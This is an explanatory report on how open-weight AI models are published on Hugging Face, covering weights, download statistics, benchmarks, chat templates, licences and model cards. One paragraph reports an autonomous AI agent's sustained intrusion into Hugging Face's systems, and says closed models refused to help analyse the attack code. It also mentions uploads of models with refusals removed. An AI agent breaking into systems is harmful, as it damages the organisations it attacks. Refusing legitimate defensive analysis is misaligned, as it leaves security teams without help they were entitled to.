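# How open-weight AI models are released on public hubs: model cards, benchmark scores and what readers can check

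## Open-weight models, public hubs and benchmark scores

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Developers publish these models on public hubs, which are websites that store model files and documentation. The largest is Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. A page called the model card describes the model and usually includes a table of benchmark scores, which are its results on standard sets of test tasks. The developer usually runs these tests.

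### Weights and what it means to release them

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. The software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers. In the simplest case, a layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W and b hold fixed numbers, and f is a simple, fixed function. After the last layer, the software has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

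The fixed numbers in W and b are the weights. During training, a program slightly adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text to improve the model's predictions. They then stay fixed, and they contain nearly everything the model learned. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular open models of 2026, has about 28 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 56 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. To run the model, a user also needs the architecture (the plan of the layers) and code, and developers normally supply or point to both.

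Most people use AI models without holding the weights. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, receives the user's text over the internet and sends back only the reply. It can then log requests, refuse some of them, change the model or withdraw it. Someone who has a copy of the weights doesn't depend on the company. They can run the model offline, train it further on their own data, remove its refusals and keep the same version for ten years. Many users still prefer to pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access, so an open-weight model is often available both as a download and as a paid service.

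In 2026, Hugging Face's security team investigated a sustained intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous AI agent. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's summer report, the team tried to study the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Attackers can use open-weight models with the same freedom, and a developer who regrets a release cannot recall the copies.

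### Open weights and open source

People often call all of these models "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. In the OSI's view, these freedoms require the developer to release not only the weights but also the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

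The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release the training data itself. Some of the data may be impossible to share, and the definition's FAQ adds that training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily go back to it when they modify a trained model.

Prominent developers do not meet even this softened requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for. Some releases are fuller. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. A permissive licence does not make up for missing information. Half of the ten most used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report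 carry an OSI-approved licence, but the OSI cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

If a model's weights are released without its training data, readers can run the model, retrain it and test it again, but they cannot look up whether the test questions were in the training data. A model that has already seen the answers may score well for that reason. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people adopt open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) count any weights on Hugging Face, whatever the licence or documentation, and consider "open-weight" the most precise term for them. The term has the same meaning here.

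### What a hub does

A hub is a site for sharing models, much as GitHub is for sharing code. Each model has a repository, a versioned folder for its weights, settings and documentation. Whenever the publisher changes a file, the system records the repository's new state as a revision, identified by a unique string of characters called a commit hash. Anyone who notes the hash can later fetch the same files, even if the publisher has since replaced the weights under the same model name.

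Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes what the company has built around this storage: discussion pages, pull requests (proposals by outsiders to change a file), access gates that publishers can put in front of a model, and download statistics. Visitors can search and sort the catalogue. Each entry typically gives the model's task, size, date of last update, and counts of downloads and likes. ModelScope is another such site, and Lambert and Brand warn that it can have meaningful traffic that Hugging Face's figures don't include.

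A model's download count can overstate or understate how much the model is used. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in each repository, by default a small settings file, including requests that ask only for a file's details and fetch no content. A program that checks each morning whether a model has changed can therefore add a download a day without downloading the weights. The company also doesn't merge repeated requests by one user, according to its *Publisher Analytics* page. Conversely, a firm that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers from its own machines adds only one download.

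### How large the hub is, and how little of it people use

In late October 2026, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960. The company's fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, the report lists over three million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small web applications. People and programs created about two million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

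Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to The AI Wire's summary of the summer report, 85.6% of the 2.96 million models then on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads each, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

The company's spring report gives a different figure, stating in March that approximately half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Growth in the number of models cannot account for the difference. Even if half of two million models had fewer than 200 downloads in March, and every model added since then also stayed below 200, the share in August would have been only about two thirds. The two reports must have counted differently, so the exact share of rarely downloaded models is uncertain. The reports do agree about the most downloaded models. In the spring report, the top 200 models (0.01%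 of the total) accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

The heavily used models also differ from the ones in the news. The AI Wire reports that only one repository is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded date from 2022 and none from 2026. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It drew 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about 85 every second, against 5,156 likes. Automated systems must make most of those downloads, while likes reflect attention in the weeks after a launch.

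A reader interested in capable general-purpose models can ignore nearly all of the three million. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of notable releases, listed 817 from 270 organisations.

### Who publishes

Large laboratories release the models that everyone else builds on. The main laboratories are Alibaba (the Qwen family), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China; Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States; and Mistral in France. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year before Hugging Face's spring report, more than any other country's.

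Chip makers now publish many models too. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation, partly to demonstrate their hardware. In September, Daws (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the hub.

Much of the rest comes from people who adapt models that others trained. Some train a model further for a special task. Others quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or convert it to another file format. Hugging Face found that industry's share of activity on the hub fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%. The summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, whereas Alibaba told Fortune (2026)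 that there were more than 300,000. The report also names Unsloth, a community account that repackages other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google.

The list of trending models from October 2026 shows these publishers side by side. DeepSeek's own release of its V4.1 Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version from DASLab, a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, had 1.38 million. Hugging Face counts downloads of the compressed format differently, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but many users of "DeepSeek" were evidently running files that DeepSeek did not make. Two more accounts on the same page offered the model with its refusals removed. The original's benchmark scores do not automatically apply to these altered versions, even where their pages repeat them.

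凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, an arithmetic benchmark might ask, "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How many minutes does the journey take?" The benchmark stores the question with its correct answer, 85. A program called an evaluation harness sends the question to the model, usually with an instruction about the form of the answer. If the model works through the sum and ends its reply with "The journey takes 85 minutes," the harness extracts the last number, compares it with the stored answer and awards one point.

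The score depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. If the model had written "1 hour and 25 minutes", the same rule would have extracted 25 and given no credit, even though the answer is correct.

The benchmark score is then the average over all the items:

score = (1/N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Here N is the number of items, and each s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 870 of 1,000 items right scores 87%.

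Many current benchmarks set long tasks instead of short questions and use more elaborate scoring than a comparison with a stored answer. A programming benchmark may give the model tools and a faulty program, then run automatic tests on the repaired version. In other benchmarks, people compare the work of two models without knowing which model produced which, and the score is a rating like a chess player's. The results cover only the tasks in the set, so generalizing from them requires caution. In Hugging Face's fall report, the best open models came within a point of the closed Claude Fable 5 on a software-engineering test. On a test of scientific work, most of the open models tested scored below 10%, while the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

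### Who relies on the scores

To judge from a benchmark score how well a model will do on their own work, people need to know whether the benchmark's tasks resemble that work, and whether the score came from the file they intend to run or from a larger, uncompressed one. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published in 2026, 18% named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge. Cost also matters, and for many buyers it will decide the choice. On that software-engineering test, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

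At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. One attraction for researchers is that a downloaded model stays the same, so another group can repeat the experiment. To do so, the group needs details that few buyers would ask about: the model revision, the exact prompts, the harness settings and the number of attempts. Without these, a researcher who gets 81% where the developer reported 87% cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the test was different.

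A regulator has to worry about the most anyone could do with a model. A low score on a test of hacking skill, for example, is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high score, using good tools and removing the model's refusals, because people who download the weights can do the same. The regulator also needs the result before the release, while the developer can still decide not to release the model.

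## What developers upload and in what order

The weights take up almost all the space in a model's repository, but people also need several much smaller files to use them properly. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in September 2026, comes with a typical set. Hugging Face lists 155 files for the model, 141 of which contain weights. The others include the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template, the default generation settings, the licence and the model card.

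### Weights and configuration

A single file of several hundred gigabytes is awkward to move, so Z.ai split the weights into 141 shards of about 5.4 gigabytes each. Each shard is a safetensors file, which starts with a list of the blocks of numbers it contains and their names, shapes and number formats. A separate index lists which shard holds each block. If a shard is missing or incomplete, most programs stop with an error. Some fill the gap with random numbers and print a warning, and the model then writes nonsense.

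Readers can check a model's total file size by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes each one uses. GLM-5.3 has 751.2 billion one-byte weights and 2.1 billion two-byte weights, which comes to 755.4 gigabytes, close to the repository's actual size of 755.7 gigabytes. A 400-gigabyte download under the same name would have to be a compressed version or an incomplete one.

The configuration file, config.json, describes the model's structure, including the type of architecture and the number and size of the layers. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The configuration sets that number to eight. If someone changed it to four, the weights would still load and the model would still answer, but it would use fewer experts per token than Z.ai trained it to use.

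The software also needs code for the architecture. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has an unusual design, so its repository includes several Python files. To load K3 with Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for running models, users have to switch on an option that runs the publisher's code on their computer. A copy of the repository on Hugging Face has 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes.

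### Tokenizer and chat template

The tokenizer files define how to cut text into tokens and which number stands for each one. The software uses that number to pick a row from the model's first table of weights. With another model's tokenizer, the software would pick the wrong rows and the output would be gibberish.

Smaller faults are harder to spot. K3's table has 163,840 rows, numbered 0 to 163,839. On Moonshot AI's discussion page, a user reported that the tokenizer contained seven markers left over from the older Kimi K2, numbered 163,840 to 163,846. If a visitor typed one of these markers and the server converted the text in the usual way, the program would look for a row that does not exist and crash. The user reproduced the error with a stand-in table of the right size, without loading the model. K3's own chat format avoids the problem.

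A language model only continues text, so a small program called the chat template writes out the whole conversation as one text, with special markers showing where each turn starts and whose it is. GLM-5.3's template begins with a line stating how much effort the model should put into reasoning, describes any tools it may use, and then adds the messages in order. It replaces any picture with a note that the model cannot process images. Finally, it adds the markers that open the model's own turn and its reasoning. Developers train a model on conversations laid out in one particular way, and its answers tend to get worse when the layout differs.

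Most templates, including GLM-5.3's, are written in Jinja, a language for filling in text. K3's is a Python program that produces the token numbers directly. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models on servers, and its developers had to write their own version of K3's template, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

Templates also contain default settings, which can change between versions of a model. GLM-5.3 accepts three levels of reasoning effort: low, high and max. Any other value, such as "medium", silently selects max, the slowest and most expensive level. xu-song, a Hugging Face user, tried to turn off reasoning with a setting from GLM-5.2's template, but the replies still contained reasoning. GLM-5.3's template does not use that setting, and the model has no mode without reasoning.

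### Default generation settings

At each step, the model produces a score z for every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are three possible tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the software picks the most likely token more often. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. At a temperature of 1, the first two tokens add up to 91%, so the software would never pick the third.

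The file generation_config.json holds the developer's default settings for generating text. For Z.ai's earlier GLM-5, these are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and three tokens that mark the end of a reply. Without these stop tokens, the software could not detect where the reply ends, and the model might go on to write the user's next message. Moonshot's file for Kimi K2.5 contains only a length limit and one stop token, so anyone who runs K2.5 without choosing a temperature gets their software's default.

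### A template fault in Kimi K2

A faulty template can lower a good model's test results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports how the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 did on Moonshot's test of tool calls, in which the model has to request a tool, such as a search, in the correct format. K2 made 1,286 valid calls and no malformed ones in 4,000 requests on Moonshot's service, but only 218 valid calls when an engineer ran the downloaded files on vLLM.

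The main cause was that the text sent to the model lacked the marker that opens its turn. K2's template added this marker only if a particular setting was on. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only settings that the model's code listed by name, and K2's code did not list this one. The text therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued that message instead of replying to it.

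Another problem was that vLLM turned empty messages into lists with one empty item, which the template copied into the conversation, including the brackets. vLLM also discarded valid calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer settings on the hub without changing the weights. The number of valid calls rose to 971 in the article's text, or 1,007 in its table, about three quarters of the official service's figure. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an additional program. Anyone who had tested the original files on vLLM would have concluded that K2 was poor at using tools.

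### Base models, chat models and the technical report

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. Post-training on good answers and solved tasks then turns the base model into the chat version that most people use. Some developers publish both. Moonshot put Kimi K2's base model in a separate repository, which people can use as a starting point for their own post-training.

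Two models with the same base can perform very differently. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base model and every improvement comes from post-training. In the card's table, GLM-5.2 scores 46.2 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and GLM-5.3 scores 66.9.

Developers usually refer readers to a technical report for details of how they built a model. The GLM-5.3 card cites a February 2026 report about GLM-5, the first model in the series. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the report as first published cannot cover how the company improved on GLM-5.2. Many readers see only the card itself, which is the file README.md.

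### How a launch unfolds

A developer first creates a private repository, which only its staff and people they invite can open. Z.ai created GLM-5.3's repository on 25 August, and Interconnects dates the public release to 4 September.

The makers of inference software, the programs that run models, often get access to a model before the public does. Five days before K3's release, vLLM (2026) published a preview describing its collaboration with Moonshot over several generations of Kimi models and the extensive new work K3 required. Normally, the software saves intermediate results for every token, so that when two requests begin with the same long document, it can process the document once. Most of K3's layers instead keep a single running state that changes with each token. vLLM therefore had to rework how it saves and reuses results, with code that Moonshot contributed. NVIDIA and AMD adapted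 the software to their chips. A few companies that both Moonshot and the vLLM team had approved tested the whole system in advance.

Many developers publish the weights, the model card and an announcement with a table of scores on the same day. Moonshot instead announced K3 in mid-July and promised the weights by July 27. The team behind vLLM, a program for running models, had proposed leaving a gap between the two. Around the time of an announcement, a developer is still finishing its product, evaluations and safety work, and the date keeps moving. Setting a separate date for the weights lets the developer settle on a final version and gives makers of software like vLLM time to test it. However, readers must wait a week or more after seeing the scores before they can test the weights.

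Moonshot met its release date, and vLLM added support the same day, with a command for running K3 on eight NVIDIA B300 chips. Few people own such a machine, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

Other accounts begin converting the files within hours of a major release. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* describes downloading the original weights, converting them to GGUF (a file format popular for running models on personal computers), and compressing some parts more heavily than others. Developers sometimes make these versions themselves. Tencent published compressed copies of its Hy3 model within eleven days, according to Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026). Z.ai's card page for GLM-5.3 at one point showed 410,000 downloads in a month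 and listed 37 compressed versions and three that others had trained further.

Z.ai launched the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), the company first offered the model for free under the name "Ox-Alpha", and users spent days guessing who had made it. Users therefore formed an opinion of the model before they saw its benchmark table. Brand and Lambert think this weakens the usual suspicion that a developer has tuned a model to the benchmarks.

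### Delayed weights and access requests

Developers may also hold back the weights for safety reasons. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks. Vetted security partners would evaluate the model in the meantime, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay lasted three weeks if the release date given by Interconnects is correct.

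A model promised as open is still closed until its developer uploads the weights. Mozilla's September chart of the ten highest-scoring models has a separate category for such models, "weights promised, not shipped". A reader who needs to run a model privately can check whether the repository contains the weight files.

Some public repositories are gated. Visitors can read the card, but before downloading the weights they have to log in, share their contact details and accept the publisher's terms. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one by one. Automated downloads fail until someone has completed these steps, so vLLM's guide *Kimi K2.5* reminds users to accept any licence terms before downloading NVIDIA's version of the model.

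GLM-5.3 has no gate. A gate controls access only to the official repository, and anyone granted access can upload the files elsewhere. Other Hugging Face accounts have uploaded complete copies of GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

### Corrections under an unchanged name

Developers often have to correct a release. FriendliAI's copy of the Kimi K2 card includes a list of changes from the summer of 2025. On 15 July, Moonshot fixed a template error that broke conversations with several tool calls. Three days later it changed the template again, along with the model's default instructions. In August it added support for messages that include a sender's name. Z.ai had to correct GLM-5.3-Flash on its first night because one version of the template had dropped support for images, which the model can process. It asked people who had already downloaded the template to download it again.

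The repository's name stays the same when developers change its template, so two people who both tested "Kimi K2" in July 2025 may have used different templates and could not tell from the name. Converted copies also vary, because they include whichever template existed when someone made them. Unsloth keeps the template of its GLM-5 conversion in a separate file of about 9 megabytes, so that users can replace it without downloading the weights again.

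Even a carefully made replacement file can break something. Someone outside Moonshot AI proposed a standard version of K3's tokenizer file that would work without running Moonshot's code. On Moonshot's discussion page, another user compared it with the original and got identical tokens for all 1,016 test texts. But the proposal lacked K3's chat template, so any attempt at a conversation ended in an error. The new tokenizer also turned the name of a control marker into the real marker when a user typed it, which the original can prevent. The tester advised Moonshot to keep the old tokenizer as the default.

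Anyone who reports a test should therefore note the revision. In Transformers, a user can request one by its commit hash. For the state of GLM-5.3 on 4 September, the command is:

`AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("zai-org/GLM-5.3", revision="aca966e4e02791568aa6a4ced368624b3d897f42")`

If the user doesn't specify a commit hash, the library downloads the newest files. The engineer who investigated Kimi K2 recorded the commit hash and the vLLM version, so others can reproduce both the failure and the fix.

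### Licences

The licence sets out what people may do with the weights. Without one, a company has no clear permission to use them. Of the eleven newest models in Interconnects' early September selection, six had the Apache 2.0 licence, two had the MIT licence, two had their developers' own licences, and one was for non-commercial use only.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that most companies' lawyers already know. MIT lets people use, modify, share and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 allows the same, and contributors also license any of their patents that the work needs. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that patent licence. Apache 2.0 also requires people who pass on modified files to mark them as changed.

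A custom licence often starts from similar wording and adds conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 is free for most users, with two exceptions for large businesses:

- A company that sells access to models, and whose total revenue including affiliates exceeds $20 million in twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

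Neither condition applies to internal use. A bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without asking permission, but a hosting company with $25 million in revenue has to negotiate. Kimi K2's licence had only the display rule. Willison notes that Moonshot no longer calls its licence "modified MIT" and consistently describes K3 as open-weight, not open source. The display rule resembles a traditional attribution requirement, but the negotiation rule conflicts directly with the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system without asking permission.

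According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. Companies that sell access to models and have over $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Only the largest cloud companies are likely to reach that threshold. Brand and Lambert still see a problem, because the total includes the revenue of "affiliates", which the English text does not define. The Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law.

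They also observe that Chinese and Western developers are moving in opposite directions on licensing. Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai adopted stricter terms for their most capable models. MiniMax M3's licence also prohibits certain uses. Some licences are much narrower, such as the one for Z.ai's old GLM-130B model, which allowed only non-commercial research and let the developer revoke it (ScanCode LicenseDB, *GLM-130B License*).

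Models in the same family can have different licences. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash are under the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 is not. The hub's licence field for GLM-5.3 reads only "other", so users have to open the licence file to find the $10 billion condition.

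## The model card and its unfilled fields

The licence field is one line of the model card. Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, introduced the idea of such a card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper proposed that anyone who releases a model should also publish a page or two about what it is for, how they tested it and where it fails.

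### The original proposal

Makers of electronic components publish datasheets with each part's performance under different test conditions. Machine learning developers had no such practice, and they often learned about a model's faults from the people it failed. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

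Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections for a card: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are whatever might change how well the model works, such as the people in a photo, the camera or the lighting. The quantitative analyses should give separate results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as age and gender.

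They wanted this breakdown because an overall score can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a face detector is right on 95% of 900 photos of lighter-skinned people and on 60% of 100 photos of darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is (855 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5%, even though it is wrong on 40% of the photos of darker-skinned people.

The paper includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. Two of its error measures are:

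false negative rate = missed smiles / all real smiles

false discovery rate = wrong "smiling" verdicts / all "smiling" verdicts

The model missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's. When it labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments, but perhaps not one for a diverse audience. They also noted on the card that the data had no labels for race or skin type, so they could not measure errors by either.

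Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to be open about gaps in their model cards. A developer who cannot describe the training data in full should at least give basic details about which groups are in it. If the developer cannot work out how likely or serious a risk is, the card should record that they considered it and that it remains unknown. No one would enforce this, and Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading results.

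### Hugging Face's version

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face and helped write its 2022 guidebook on model cards. On the hub, a card starts with a metadata header, a few lines that software reads, and continues with text for people. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the header of camembert-base, a French language model, as an example:

```
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
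---
```

The hub uses these lines to list the model as a French model, released under the MIT licence and trained on the Oscar dataset. Visitors can find it by filtering the catalogue by language or licence. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, publishers can also enter the model's task, the software library it needs, a newer version and the base model they started from. The hub links to the base model and lets users search for the fine-tuned, compressed and merged models made from it. If a publisher leaves out the base model, users may not find the new model through that search.

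The header can also hold benchmark scores, which the hub displays next to the card. A function in Hugging Face's Python library checks whether a card follows the hub's rules. It can catch a malformed entry, but it can't confirm that the model was trained on the Oscar dataset.

Below the header, publishers can write what they like. The template that Hugging Face suggests has 14 main sections, six of them marked optional, including the technical specifications and the names of the card's authors. The hub hosts cards with every section blank, so in practice all of them are optional. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among three roles, all of which a hobbyist working alone has to fill: the developer who ran the training, someone who studies technology's effects on society (such as a lawyer or an ethicist), and a project organiser.

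The template has sections that the 2019 proposal lacked, such as environmental impact and code for getting started. It still has a section for results by task, domain and population group, a breakdown that was central to the proposal, but Hugging Face observes that publishers mostly use this section for overall benchmark scores.

### How cards get written

Some publishers write the card by hand, under whatever headings they find useful. The text is then written for that particular model, but readers can't tell which topics the publisher considered and left out.

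Others start from the blank template. Hugging Face's software fills in the few values that the publisher supplies and prints "[More Information Needed]" in most of the other fields. The Transformers library can also add the blank template automatically when someone uploads a model. Another Hugging Face upload tool writes a card with just one sentence and three placeholders for the code, paper and documentation.

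Training software can also draft the text. Transformers includes a program called the Trainer, which trains a model on new data and then writes a card from what it recorded. It adds the tag "generated_from_trainer" and a comment advising the author to proofread and complete the card, then remove the comment. Browsers don't display the comment, so readers have to open the raw README.md file to see it.

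Hugging Face's *test_trainer* is one of these cards. Its first sentence describes the model as a fine-tuned version of an unnamed base model, trained on "the None dataset". The card reports a loss (a measure of error) of 0.0033 on unspecified test data. The sections for the model's description and intended uses contain only "More information needed".

The package host Gemfury has an older copy of the code that writes these cards. The program inserts names into fixed sentences. When a name is missing, it can print "None", the programming language Python's value for something missing, in the name's place. Under three headings, the program always writes "More information needed", whatever it has recorded.

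Some of the sentences the program writes can be false. If it has no name for the base model, it writes that the model "was trained from scratch". By default, it also writes this when the user loaded the base model from a folder on their own computer, even though the model was fine-tuned. If the user hasn't entered a licence, the program copies the base model's licence into the header, and a reader may assume the publisher chose it.

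The card for *gpt2* (2023), a fine-tuned model on a Polish university's server, gives an accuracy of 0.9355 on "an unknown dataset", but the list of results in its header is empty. The program that generated the card adds a score to that list only if it has the task, the dataset and the metric. According to a comment in the code, it drops incomplete results so that the hub won't reject the card. An empty list therefore doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. Still, the score is of little use to readers who don't know what the test was. For example, if the model sorts texts into categories and 94% of the test texts belonged to one category, a program that always guessed that category would score slightly higher.

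Some users ignore the advice to proofread the card. In January 2026, one user uploaded a retrained BERT model to Hugging Face with a card that still contains the comment giving this advice. The name in the card's header is "<YOUR_HUGGING_FACE_USERNAME>/bert-base", presumably copied from a tutorial.

### A blank card, line by line

The model card in the Hugging Face repository mudit23/test_model is the unedited template that the Transformers library generated. Its header contains only the library name and an empty list of tags, with no licence. The title is "Model Card for Model ID", with the placeholder "Model ID" where the model's name should be. Below it is a generic sentence explaining that the card was generated automatically.

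The next seven fields, for the developer, funder, person sharing the model, model type, language, licence and base model, all contain the placeholder. Elsewhere on the page, the hub offers sample code for text classification, a task it normally infers from config.json, so the model probably sorts texts into categories. The card does not specify the categories or the language.

The fields for a code repository, a paper and a demo are also blank. The model may have none of these, or the owner may not have added the links. The three fields about uses are blank too, so readers can't tell whether the owner considered which uses would be unsuitable.

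The section on bias, risks and limitations also has a placeholder, but the "Recommendations" below it contain a complete sentence. It begins "Users (both direct and downstream) should be made aware of the risks" and goes on to mention biases and limitations without naming any. The sentence is part of the template, so it appears on every card whose owner doesn't edit or remove it.

The "How to Get Started" section refers to code below, but there is only another placeholder there. The hub automatically adds the working code at the top of the page. The training section has blanks for the data, its preparation, the number format and the speed. The evaluation section has blanks for the test data, factors, metrics and results, followed by an empty "Summary" section. The "Factors" field is what remains of Mitchell and colleagues' central request. A hidden comment defines it as subpopulations or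 domains, but people who read only the finished page won't see that definition.

The environmental section links to a carbon emissions calculator, but a reader can't use it for this model because the hardware, hours, cloud provider and region are blank. The emissions field is blank too, as are the remaining sections, from technical specifications to a contact address. The card has 39 bracketed placeholders in total. Judging by the name test_model, the owner was trying out the upload function and didn't expect anyone to rely on the result.

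### Which sections publishers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched the cards for keywords typical of each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
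| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Publishers evidently wrote about how they made a model far more often than about how well it worked. Software may explain part of the difference. Automatic tools wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections, and the Trainer automatically lists settings such as the learning rate. Software can't write the limitations this way, because someone has to look for them first.

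A section can also lack the information named in its heading. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in a product. All these figures predate the release of ChatGPT, and the hub now has more than forty times as many models as it did then.

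Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group:

effect = change in downloads with new cards − change in downloads without

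Average downloads rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect on that batch.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the control models were online during the same holiday. With such small groups, the 29% increase in downloads could be partly luck. Even a real increase would not mean that users understood the models better.

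### Which questions a full card would answer

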